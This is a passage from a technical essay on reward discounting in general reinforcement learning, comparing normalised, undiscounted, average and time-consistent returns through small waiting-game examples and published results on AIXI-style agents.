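The arguments above rely on all policies having the same remaining weight. Majeed's general definition of discounting does not guarantee this, because it lets a reward's weight depend on the history up to the reward's arrival. He requires only that the largest expected total weight over all policies be positive and finite. Such weights can represent a discount factor that varies from state to state, so a policy can influence how much weight its future rewards receive.

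Normalisation can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent can choose between two paths. On the long path, γ is 0.9 and every reward is 0.5. On the short path, the agent receives one reward of 1 with weight 1, and all later rewards have weight 0.

| Path | Return | Total weight | Return divided by total weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unnormalised return favours the long path, which contains more discounted reward, while the normalised return favours the short path, which has a higher average reward. The right answer depends on what the loss of weight represents. If it represents the end of the agent's opportunities, only the unnormalised return penalises losing them.

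Under the average, extra reward can also make a path worse. Suppose the short path continues, after its reward of 1, with 0.5 at every later step and the usual weights for γ = 0.9. The later rewards add 4.5 to the return, raising it to 5.5. But the total weight rises from 1 to 10, so the normalised return falls from 1 to 0.55. An agent that maximised the average would therefore prefer to stop after the first reward.

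An agent that maximises the normalised return might also abandon its own plans. Suppose the agent must first pass through ten steps with reward 0 and weight 1 each, and then choose between the original two paths with their weights unchanged. At the start, the normalised return is 5/20 = 0.25 for the long path and 1/11, or about 0.09, for the short one, so the agent plans to take the long path. After the ten steps, the normalised returns are 0.5 and 1, so the agent switches to the short path although it has learnt nothing new. The unnormalised returns are 5 and 1 at both times.

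When the path is random, there are two ways to normalise the expected return. If a fair coin decides between the two original paths, averaging the normalised returns gives (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, while dividing the expected return by the expected weight gives 3/5.5, or about 0.55. The two calculations give the same result when the weights depend only on time.

One cannot always build the division into the weights, as one can in the geometric case. The first reward of 1 would need a normalised weight of 1 if the path then stops, and 0.1 if it continues. When that reward arrives, the agent may not yet have decided which will happen, so the weight would depend on the future, which Majeed's definition rules out. Dividing every return by the same positive constant, such as the largest possible total weight, keeps the returns in the same order. Here that constant is 10, and the two original paths receive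 0.5 and 0.1.

### Conventions in the literature

The same stream of rewards can have different values across works on general reinforcement learning, because they differ in where the weights start and in whether they normalise the return. The table below shows the value at the first step when every reward is 1 and the weights are geometric with γ = 0.9.

| Work | Weights | Division | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
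| Majeed | Restart at every step | None | 10 |
| Kim and Lee | Restart at every step | By 1/(1−γ) | 1 |
| Leike | Fixed to time steps | By Γ at the present step | 1 |
| *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* | Fixed to time steps | None | 9 |

The 9 arises because the first reward has weight γ rather than 1. In that paper, Wyeth and Hutter define the value only from the beginning of the interaction, and they note that other authors often divide it by the sum of all the weights. This sum is a constant, so omitting the division does not make values vanish over time. Kim and Lee switch to dividing by Γ at the present step when they extend their results to other discount sequences.

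Aslanides mixes both conventions on one page. He defines the value as an expected discounted sum, without normalising it, but his recursion for it contains the factor 1/Γ. He then says he will omit the normalisation because it clutters the notation. The recursion is correct only for normalised values. If every reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the normalised value is 1, and the recursion gives (1 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1. With the unnormalised value of 10, it gives (1 + 9 × 10)/10 = 9.1 instead of 10.

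"Unnormalised" has another, unrelated meaning in this field when it describes a semimeasure, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Solomonoff normalisation rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, which changes the probabilities of percepts and not the weights of rewards. Unlike multiplying the return by a constant factor, this can change the best action even for an agent that considers only the next reward. Suppose one action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and a reward of 0 with probability 0.2, with the other half of the probability missing, while another action yields 0.5 for certain. The first action is worth 0.3 before rescaling and 0.6 after, so rescaling makes it the better choice.

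## Undiscounted goals tested on small environments

Discounting, normalised or not, keeps a return finite by giving later rewards less weight. Majeed also lists three undiscounted returns, which weight every reward they count equally: the sum of all future rewards, the average over a finite number of steps, and the average over infinitely many steps. He considers them natural but hard to define for a broad class of environments. A small environment in which the agent only has to decide when to act shows these difficulties clearly.

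At each step t = 1, 2, 3, … the agent either waits or takes. Waiting gives a reward of 0. Taking at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, which is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Once the agent has taken, its actions have no effect. In version A, it receives the reward once, immediately after taking, and nothing afterwards. In version B, it receives the same reward at every later step. Version A is essentially Example 15 in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter.

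A discounting agent has a best policy in both versions. Suppose it has reached step t without taking. In version A, taking now is worth 1 − 1/t, or (t−1)/t. Waiting one step and then taking is worth γ(1 − 1/(t+1)), or γt/(t+1). Waiting is therefore better if

γt/(t+1) > (t−1)/t, which means γ > (t−1)(t+1)/t² = 1 − 1/t²

In version B, both options are worth 1/(1−γ) times as much, so the condition is the same. The threshold 1 − 1/t² is 0 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2, about 0.889 at step 3 and 0.9375 at step 4. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore waits three times and takes at step 4. The threshold keeps rising, so waiting longer lowers the value. In version A, the value at step 1 of planning to take at step 4 is about 0.547, compared with 0.540 for step 3 and 0.525 for step 5. A more patient agent with γ = 0.999 takes at step 32.

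The undiscounted returns lead to quite different behaviour:

| What the agent maximises | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum with γ = 0.9 | Takes at step 4 | Takes at step 4 |
| Sum of all future rewards | No best policy | Infinite for every take after step 1 |
| Sum over steps 1 to 100 | Takes at step 100 | Takes at step 10 |
| Sum over the next 100 steps, replanned at every step | Never takes | Takes at step 10 or 11 |
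| Average over an endless future | All policies equal | No best policy |

### The infinite sum

The simplest undiscounted return adds up everything:

Gₙ = Rₙ₊₁ + Rₙ₊₂ + Rₙ₊₃ + …

An undiscounted goal is admissible only if the expected total reward stays below a common bound for all policies. Majeed's example is an environment where every policy reaches an absorbing state with probability 1. The agent cannot leave this state, and every reward there is 0. This keeps the expected total bounded in a finite MDP, but not always in a general environment. For example, a game might pay 1 per step and last 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. The game always ends, but its expected total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

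Negative rewards cause a further problem because the infinite sum may have no value. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows only non-negative rewards for the infinite sum, although it allows negative ones for its other objectives.

Another way to keep the sum finite is to restrict the environments. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence based on an agent's expected total reward, and they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent then needs no discount factor, because the environment's rewards already reflect how much timing matters. For example, multiplying an environment's successive rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can keep their total within the limit.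 An agent that maximises the plain sum of these smaller rewards behaves like one that discounts the original rewards with γ = 0.5.

No environment of this kind can give a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, objects that the bound on total reward does not reflect reality, and a commenter replies that without it one might have to compare infinities. In version B, for example, taking at step 2 and taking at step 100 both give infinite total reward.

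Version A satisfies Legg and Hutter's restriction, since its total is always below 1, but it has no best policy. Taking at step t gives a total of 1 − 1/t, and taking one step later always adds 1/(t(t+1)). Waiting forever gives 0. Choosing the step at random gives an expected total below 1, so taking at a late enough fixed step gives more.

A near-optimal policy is easy to find. An agent that takes at step 100, or immediately if it is already past step 100, is never more than 0.01 below the optimal value. However, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest optimal action value waits forever and earns nothing. Before the agent takes, the optimal value is 1 at every step, so waiting has an optimal action value of 1, while taking has an optimal action value of 1 − 1/t. The same rule produces an optimal policy under discounting, because the value still to come shrinks as the agent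 looks further ahead. In version A without discounting, that value stays at 1 however long the agent has waited.

Wyeth and Hutter express the problem in terms of continuity. A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps converge to its own utility as n grows. In version A, waiting forever has a utility of 0, but after any number of waits the agent can still obtain almost 1, so the utilities do not converge. With discounting, any utility the agent can still obtain after n waits is less than γⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the utilities converge.

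Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but one can exist without it. If taking gave a reward of exactly 1 at any step, the undiscounted utility would still be discontinuous. Every policy that eventually takes would nevertheless be optimal, so the agent would have no reason to take at step 1 rather than at step 1,000,000.

The sum also has a best policy if the interaction ends with a fixed probability after each step, whatever the agent does. If that probability is 0.1, the interaction continues after each step with probability 0.9, so the agent's expected total equals the discounted return with γ = 0.9, and the agent takes at step 4. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list such random endings among the cases in which a discount factor describes the environment. They call the discount factor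 artificial when the environment has no such feature.

### Fixed and sliding horizons

Majeed's second return averages the rewards over a finite number of steps T, the horizon:

Gₙ = (Rₙ₊₁ + Rₙ₊₂ + … + Rₙ₊T) / T

No reward exceeds 1, so the average does not either, and the return is therefore admissible in every environment. Majeed lets T vary with the step and the history. His definition covers a fixed lifetime, in which T falls by one at each step, and standard reinforcement learning episodes, after which the environment resets. It also covers a horizon set by someone outside the agent, such as a human instructor.

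The history up to step n must determine T. Chess does not strictly meet this condition, because a game's length depends on later moves. However, a designer can add steps with a reward of 0 until every game has the same length. If T is the same for all available actions, the agent can simply maximise the sum.

With a fixed lifetime of 100 steps, the agent in version A waits until step 100 and receives 0.99. In version B, waiting uses up steps on which the agent could have been earning. Taking at step t leaves 101 − t payments of 1 − 1/t, and the total is

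(101 − t)(1 − 1/t) = 102 − t − 101/t

This is greatest at step 10, where it equals 81.9. With a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the agent would take at step 10,000 in version A and at step 100 in version B.

The best policy thus depends on when the interaction ends. Hutter's 2000 paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, treats the agent's lifetime as the correct horizon if the designer knows it. The designer usually doesn't know it, because people often decide how long to run a system based on the quality of its output. Another paper on AIXI, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the lifespan as the model's only significant arbitrary choice. A fixed horizon therefore avoids an arbitrary γ only if the task has a known end.

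If the interaction has no known end, the agent can look the same number of steps ahead each time it acts, so its horizon moves forward by one step each time. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, used such a horizon in what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Before each action, their agent looks for the action with the highest expected total reward over the next m steps, given its whole history. An exact search would have to consider every sequence of actions and percepts, and with two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 steps.

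The agent samples possible futures from its model of the environment. It tries promising actions more often, but keeps testing the others. When a sample reaches a history that the search has not explored, the agent chooses the remaining actions at random until the sample is m steps long. Veness and colleagues say their equations could also accommodate discounting, but they preferred a finite horizon because it agrees with AIXI and keeps the presentation simple.

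In version A, an exact planner with a sliding horizon never takes. With a horizon of 100, it plans at step 1 to take at step 100 for a reward of 0.99. At step 2 its horizon extends to step 101, where taking pays about 0.9901, so it postpones. It does the same at every later step and never receives a reward, even though each postponement raises the planned reward by at most 0.0001. The same happens with any horizon of two or more steps, because taking at the end of the horizon always pays more than taking now. An approximate planner might take by accident, since errors in its estimates could easily exceed such small gains.

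*General Discounting versus Average Reward* says that agents with a moving horizon are liable to change their minds, but that the method can work in practice. It works well in version B. At step n, taking immediately is worth 100(1 − 1/n) over the next 100 steps, while taking one step later is worth 99(1 − 1/(n+1)). Waiting a step is worth more before step 10, both options are worth 90 at step 10, and taking immediately is worth more after that. The agent therefore takes at step 10 or 11. By waiting a step, it loses one reward within the horizon in version B but nothing in version A.

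Finite horizons also make some questions easier to settle by computation. Latha and colleagues study environments with finitely many states, only partly visible to the agent, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. They ask whether the agent can guarantee an expected return above a given threshold. An algorithm can always answer this for a finite horizon, but no algorithm can answer it in every case for the undiscounted infinite sum, the long-run average or the discounted sum. An algorithm can still approximate the discounted value to any desired precision.

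### The limit average and lazy agents

The remaining return averages the rewards over T steps and lets T grow without bound:

Gₙ = lim inf as T → ∞ of (Rₙ₊₁ + Rₙ₊₂ + … + Rₙ₊T) / T

If the running average settles on a number, the return is that number. The "lim inf" matters only if the average never settles.

In version A, the limit average is 0 for every policy, because a single payment's contribution to the average over the first T steps shrinks to 0 as T grows. Never taking is therefore as good as taking. In version B, an agent that takes at step t has an average of (T − t + 1)(1 − 1/t)/T over the first T steps, which approaches 1 − 1/t. No policy is optimal, because taking one step later always gives a higher limit, but never taking gives 0. The return is still admissible, since it cannot exceed 1.

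This failure depends on payoffs that keep growing. If they stopped growing at 0.99, every policy that takes at step 100 or later would be optimal, including one that takes at step 1,000,000. Majeed calls agents that delay in this way "lazy". If an agent earns 0 for the first k steps and 1 from then on, its average over T steps is (T − k)/T = 1 − k/T, which approaches 1 however large k is. Even infinitely many wasted steps can leave the limiting average unchanged. An agent that earns 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 at all other steps, wastes at most √T of the first T steps, so its average also approaches 1. Under discounting, every wasted step lowers the return.

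The limit average does not penalise laziness, since an agent that earns 1 from the start has the same limit average as one that first wastes a million steps. Majeed says that it unfairly rewards laziness, which is less accurate, although longer delays do bring a higher return in version B.

Hutter gives a related example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. An agent that works for s consecutive days may take s² days of holiday. Each day of work gives a reward of 0, and each day of holiday gives a positive reward, here 1. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days should work for 10 days and rest for 100, and one with a lifetime of 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. Hutter considers this the desired behaviour for a finite lifetime. As the lifetime grows without bound, however, the agent postpones its holiday indefinitely and its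 total reward is 0, the worst possible result.

An agent that maximises the limit average can avoid this outcome. It can work for 1 day and rest for 1, then work for 2 and rest for 4, then work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After 100 rounds it has worked for 5,050 days and rested for 338,350, so it has spent about 1.5% of its time working. That share keeps shrinking, and the average reward approaches 1, the highest possible. The failure in Hutter's example comes from finding the best plan for each finite lifetime and then letting the lifetime go to infinity. In version B, an agent cannot raise its average by repeating rounds, because it can take only once.

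### Averages that never settle

Some policies have no ordinary limit average. Suppose an agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, and it chooses 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps, and so on. Its average reward is exactly 1/3 at the end of each block of zeros but approaches 2/3 at the ends of successive blocks of ones, so it never converges.

The lim inf is the lower of the two levels, 1/3. More precisely, it is the limit, as T grows, of the lowest level the running average reaches after step T. It always exists and lies between 0 and 1, so the return is admissible in every environment. Majeed points this out, but in a footnote he calls the device a "cheap trick" and doubts that it orders policies meaningfully. He expects it to extend undiscounted reinforcement learning to only a few more domains, because it equals the ordinary limit whenever that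 limit exists.

A simple example supports his doubt. Swapping the zeros and ones in the sequence above gives another sequence with a lim inf of 1/3. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to decide which of the two sequences to follow. Its expected reward is 0.5 at every step, but its return is 1/3 whichever sequence it follows, so its value is also 1/3. Under the lim inf, it therefore ranks below an agent that earns 0.4 at every step, although the coin-tossing agent has the higher expected total over any number of steps.

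Using the lim sup, the upper level, causes the opposite error. The coin-tossing agent's value becomes 2/3, higher than that of an agent that earns 0.6 at every step. Taking the expectation before the limit gives 0.5, which seems right. Dewanto and Gallagher define average reward this way, but they consider only finite MDPs and stationary policies, for which the average converges. The choice between lim sup and lim inf can matter less for other purposes. Latha and colleagues, for example, obtain the same complexity results with either.

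### The case for average reward in recoverable environments

According to Majeed, researchers usually apply the limit average to environments that are ergodic or at least allow recovery from mistakes, which he regards as a severe restriction. Dewanto and Gallagher make a strong case for average reward in environments that meet this restriction. They concentrate on recurrent MDPs, finite MDPs where the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy they consider. The average reward of such a policy does not depend on the starting state, so one policy can be best for all starting states. In these MDPs, a policy with the highest average reward is also optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

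Laziness is not a problem in their setting, because an agent whose choices depend only on the current state cannot waste a million steps and then improve. If it chooses a bad action in some state, it repeats the mistake on every later visit, which lowers its average. This protection comes partly from the restriction on policies, since an agent that uses its whole history can count its steps, waste the first million and then act well without lowering its limit average, even in a recurrent MDP.

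The main practical argument for average reward is that the designer does not have to choose γ. Dewanto and Gallagher tested Q-learning with various discount factors on a grid-navigation task. Higher values slowed learning, while values that were too low led to policies with a lower average reward. The threshold for this task was about 0.83, but it varied with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among tasks of the same type. They note that it is hard to determine even for someone who knows the environment completely. They also note that researchers usually judge a trained agent by its total reward over a fixed number of steps, which is closer to average reward than to a discounted sum.

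In Version B, a poorly chosen γ can substantially reduce the agent's total reward. The agent with γ = 0.9 takes at step 4 and earns 0.75 per step from then on, collecting about 7,498 over 10,000 steps. An agent that waited until step 100 would collect about 9,802.

Dewanto and Gallagher acknowledge that average reward fails to distinguish between policies in tasks that end. In one of their examples, two policies each collect a total reward of 2 before reaching a final state where all rewards are 0. Both have an average reward of 0, although the one that collects more of its reward at the first step is better under discounting. To fix this, they replace the final state with a reset step, which gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to the start.

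The same change gives version A a best policy. If the agent takes at step t of each round and then spends one step on the reset, its average reward is

(1 − 1/t) / (t + 1) = (t − 1) / (t(t + 1))

This equals 1/6 for t = 2 and t = 3, falls to 0.15 for t = 4, and keeps falling as t grows. Varying t between rounds cannot raise the average above 1/6. The reset penalises waiting, because each extra step delays all later rounds. Including a reset is sensible when modelling a task the agent will repeat, but not one it faces only once.

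Version B also has a best policy if the agent can reverse its decision. If each new take replaces the previous one, the agent can take at every step and earn 1 − 1/t after step t, so its average reward approaches 1.

But in general reinforcement learning, the agent does not know in advance whether its environment allows such recovery. Dewanto and Gallagher note that average-reward algorithms must estimate or assume how the states are connected, whereas the theory of discounted reward holds however they are connected. Majeed sees no undiscounted return that clearly works in almost every environment of interest.

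## Other discount sequences: time consistency in theory and simulation

The return that Majeed adopts is a special case of his general definition of discounting:

Gₙ = w(n,1)Rₙ₊₁ + w(n,2)Rₙ₊₂ + w(n,3)Rₙ₊₃ + …

Here w(n,m) is the weight that the agent at step n gives to the reward m steps later. It may also depend on the history up to that reward. The following table shows some common choices.

| Discounting | w(n,m) | First three weights at step 1 | First three weights at step 10 |
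|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | γ^(m−1) | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1, β = 2 | 1/(1+κ(m−1))^β | 1, 1/4, 1/9 | 1, 1/4, 1/9 |
| Power-law, β = 2 | 1/(n+m)^β | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 1/121, 1/144, 1/169 |
| Finite lifetime, last reward at step 11 | 1 if n+m ≤ 11, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sliding horizon of two steps | 1 if m ≤ 2, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

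State-based discounting also fits the definition. Each state has its own discount factor, and a reward's weight is the product of the factors of the states visited before it. If a safe room has a factor of 0.99 and a dangerous room has a factor of 0.5, a reward that comes after two steps in the safe room and one in the dangerous room has a weight of about 0.49.

Majeed requires the total weight to be positive and finite. Hyperbolic weights with β = 1 fail this requirement because their sum is infinite (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … when κ is 1), so β must exceed 1. Finite-lifetime weights satisfy it only until the lifetime ends, when the total drops to 0.

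### Keeping to a plan

An agent that compares policies at step 1 chooses an action for every history it might reach. When it reaches one of those histories, it can compare its options again, using the discount weights it has at that step. The agent is time consistent if its earlier plan is still the best. Taking an umbrella after seeing rain is not a change of plan, because the policy already specified what to do if it rained. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

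Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its plan. Suppose the weights are 1/(1+delay)², where an immediate reward has delay 0, and the agent can choose either a reward of 0.6 or a reward of 1.0 one step later. The table compares the values of the two options at various delays, under these weights and under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9.

| Steps until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 0.6 | Hyperbolic: 1.0 | Geometric: 0.6 | Geometric: 1.0 |
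|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.486 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.437 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.354 | 0.531 |

Five steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the larger reward. By the time the smaller reward of 0.6 is two steps away, the agent prefers it and ends up taking it. For the geometric agent, the larger reward is worth 1.5 times as much as the smaller one at every distance. A geometric agent with γ = 0.5 would also take the 0.6, but it would have planned to do so from the start.

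People show similar reversals. Many prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Lattimore and Hutter cite this finding in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013) and note that hyperbolic discounting can explain it.

They trace the underlying model to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1937 expressed the utility of a stream of consumption as a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the delay. In 1955, Robert Strotz showed that unless such weights are geometric, there is some situation in which the best plan changes as time passes. Strotz worked in continuous time and, like Samuelson, assumed that people discount in the same way throughout their lives.

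### Which weights are time consistent

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped that assumption and determined exactly which weights are consistent when they can change with the agent's age. At every step n, the weights on future rewards must be a positive multiple αₙ of the weights the agent gave to the same rewards at step 1:

w(n,m) = αₙ × w(1, n+m−1) for every m ≥ 1

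Weights that meet this condition are consistent because multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. The later paper shows that the condition is also necessary by constructing an environment in which any other weights lead to a change of plan. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives the reward at step 20 half the weight of the reward at step 19, but later gives it 0.7 times the weight. The agent can choose between a reward of 0.6 at step 19 and a reward of 1 at step 20. At first, it compares 0.6 with 0.5 and plans to take the earlier reward. Later, it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and prefers to wait. Whenever two such ratios differ, setting the earlier reward halfway between them produces this reversal.

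Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If an agent restarts the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … at every step, at step 2 it gives weights w₁, w₂, … to the rewards that had weights w₂, w₃, … at step 1. The two lists are proportional only if w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂ = …, so each weight must be the same multiple of the one before. Majeed's return has a recursion with a constant γ because of this same property. Majeed also allows γ = 0, which technically fails the definition of consistency because the agent at step 1 is indifferent to everything after the next reward. But this indifference also means that the agent has no preferences about those later rewards that its later choices could violate.

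If the weights do not have to restart, many other weight sequences are consistent. Any list of weights attached to fixed time steps, as in power-law discounting or a finite lifetime, satisfies the condition with αₙ = 1. Apart from rescalings of these, such as dividing the return by the remaining weight, no other weights that depend only on time are consistent. The theorem does not cover state-based weights, but similar reasoning applies if every factor is positive. This is because when the agent reaches a history, the factors it has already passed multiply all of its remaining options equally.

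A sliding horizon is time-inconsistent, and in version A of the waiting game it led the agent to forever postpone taking. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* uses a fixed lifetime to avoid such changes of plan. Lattimore and Hutter note, however, that game-playing programs commonly use a sliding horizon, since they search to a fixed depth, and that serious inconsistency seems rare there. They suggest this is because most strategic games lack rewards that encourage endless postponement.

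Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter add up how much the weights change from each step to the next and show that this sum bounds the agent's loss from changing its plans, as judged by its weights at step 1. Rounding errors in geometric weights are therefore mostly harmless, as is ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant cutoff. With γ = 0.99 and a cutoff of 459 steps, the bound is about 1, compared with a largest possible value of about 99. In version A, an agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only two steps ahead still takes at step 4.

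### Agents that expect to change their minds

An agent with inconsistent weights may do what seems best at each step, expecting to carry out the rest of its plan. If it knows its preferences will change, it can do better by restricting its later choices. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours away alcohol in the morning because temptation will be stronger in the evening.

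An agent that cannot commit to its future actions can treat its decisions as a game with a different player at each step. Each player chooses one action and evaluates the resulting rewards with the weights for that step. In one example from the paper, the first player can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take a reward of 1 and let the second player choose between two continuations. The first player's weights on the three rewards are 2, 1 and 2, and the second player's weights on the second and third rewards are 3 and 1.

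| Rewards | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first player would most like the rewards 1, 1, 3, but the second player would choose 1, 3, 0. The first player foresees this and takes the 4. A way to commit the second player to 1, 1, 3 would raise the first player's value from 8 to 9, so it would be worth up to 1 to the first player.

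This backward reasoning gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating at its own step, given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists for any weights with a finite sum if the action and observation sets are finite and rewards are bounded. They cut the environment off at later and later steps, find an equilibrium for each finite version by backward reasoning, and show that some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original environment.

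There may be more than one equilibrium. Suppose an agent with a sliding horizon of two steps can take a single reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. In one equilibrium, the agent takes the reward at odd steps and waits at even ones, which yields 1/2. In the other it does the reverse, which yields 2/3. Both avoid endless waiting, since each player that takes the reward knows that its successor would wait and that anything later falls outside its horizon. The first player prefers the second equilibrium and can reach it by waiting, but Lattimore and Hutter know of no general rule for choosing among equilibria. They regard this as a further reason to use consistent weights.

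Some of these equilibria cannot be reproduced by any list of weights. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that faces one of two versions of a game like the one above, chosen at random. In one version it rejects the rewards 1, 1, 3 in favour of 4 because it expects its successor to deviate, and in the other it prefers 1, 1, 3 to 4. An agent that maximised a single weighted sum would have to rank the two streams the same way in both versions.

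*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* applies the game approach to agents whose discount factor changes over time. At each step, such an agent discounts all future rewards geometrically with that step's factor. An agent that uses 0.9 now and 0.99 later is time-inconsistent, because the two factors give the same future rewards different relative weights. Raising γ as an agent ages to make it more patient therefore causes time inconsistency, which geometric discounting with a constant γ avoids.

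### Constant and growing horizons

An agent can become more patient without becoming inconsistent if its weights are attached to fixed time steps. For example, suppose the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)), which equals 1/t − 1/(t+1). In the sum of all weights from step t onwards, everything cancels except the first term:

Γ = (1/t − 1/(t+1)) + (1/(t+1) − 1/(t+2)) + … = 1/t

Over the next t steps, the remaining weight falls from 1/t to 1/(2t), so half of it always lies within those steps, and 99% lies within the next 99t. With geometric weights, the number of steps that contain half or 99% of the remaining weight doesn't depend on the agent's age.

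| Step of the next reward | Steps carrying half the weight, 1/(t(t+1)) | Steps carrying 99%, 1/(t(t+1)) | Steps carrying half, γ = 0.99 | Steps carrying 99%, γ = 0.99 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 69 | 459 |
| 10 | 10 | 990 | 69 | 459 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 69 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 69 | 459 |

The choice between a reward of 0.6 and a reward of 1.0 one step later shows why this growing patience is time-consistent. The weight at step t+1 is t/(t+2) times the weight at step t. If the smaller reward comes at step 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the agent takes the smaller reward. If it comes at step 20, the ratio is about 0.91 and the agent waits. The ratio depends on when the rewards arrive, not on how far away they are, so at step 1 the agent already plans to wait at step 20. The hyperbolic agent's preference changes because its ratio depends on how far away the rewards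 are.

Hutter has long favoured growing horizons for universal agents, which should handle any task. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he objects that exponential damping introduces an arbitrary time scale. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* calls geometric discounting "no real solution" because of its effective horizon. It contrasts geometric weights with the power law k^(−α), whose horizon at step k is proportional to k. Hutter suggests that humans behave similarly, with people aged k years usually planning about k years ahead.

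*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later presentation of Hutter's theory, describes a still more far-sighted option. This option gives the reward at step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^1,000,000, have short programs, so a few very distant rewards have far more weight than under a power law. No program can compute these weights exactly.

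Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) argues that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. According to the paper, an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 1/(1−γ) = 20 steps ahead. This limit is too strict, since about 36% of the agent's discount weight lies beyond 20 steps and could easily change its decision. But the underlying argument is sound, because with bounded rewards and a fixed γ, sufficiently distant rewards have almost no influence.

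A designer who uses a power law still has to make arbitrary choices about the exponent and where to start counting. An agent that numbers its first reward 1,000 instead of 1 will be patient from the outset. In 2000, Hutter was unsure whether the horizon might turn out to be central to universal agents or whether it might be enough to pick a simple but huge lifespan, such as 2^(2^16) steps.

A growing horizon also complicates planning. Suppose an agent with weights 1/(t(t+1)) faces a one-off choice between a reward of 0.6 now and 1.0 a step later. It takes the smaller reward if the choice comes early and waits if it comes late, so its best action depends on the step as well as the state. This is a problem for Majeed's abstractions, because histories with the same label may need different actions.

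### Simulations from 2017

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) added geometric, hyperbolic and power-law discounting to the AIXIjs demonstration software and compared them. The agent chose between two actions in a small deterministic MDP. One action always gave a reward of 4 and returned the agent to the start. The other gave 0 for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward yielded 792, and always pursuing the large reward yielded 33,000.

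The agent approximated AIμ, which knows the true environment and maximises its expected return. It chose actions with the sampling method of Veness and colleagues, using 10,000 samples and looking 10 steps ahead for geometric and hyperbolic weights, and using 100,000 samples and looking 7 steps ahead for power-law weights.

| Discounting | Setting | Reported behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---:|
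| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Always takes the small reward | 792 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1.0 | Always pursues the large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, β = 1 | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | Always takes the small reward | 792 |
| Hyperbolic, β = 1 | κ = 1.8 | Plans to pursue the large reward later, but never does | 792 |
| Hyperbolic, β = 1 | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | Always pursues the large reward | 33,000 |
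| Power-law | β = 1.01 | Takes small rewards for about 100 steps, then gradually switches | 15,412 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two policies. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to the search, reasoning that the policies must have similar values at that setting. Under the published rewards, however, pursuing the large reward is worth about 31.7 and taking small rewards is worth 8, so an exact planner would easily choose the large reward. Search error is still a likely cause of the switching.

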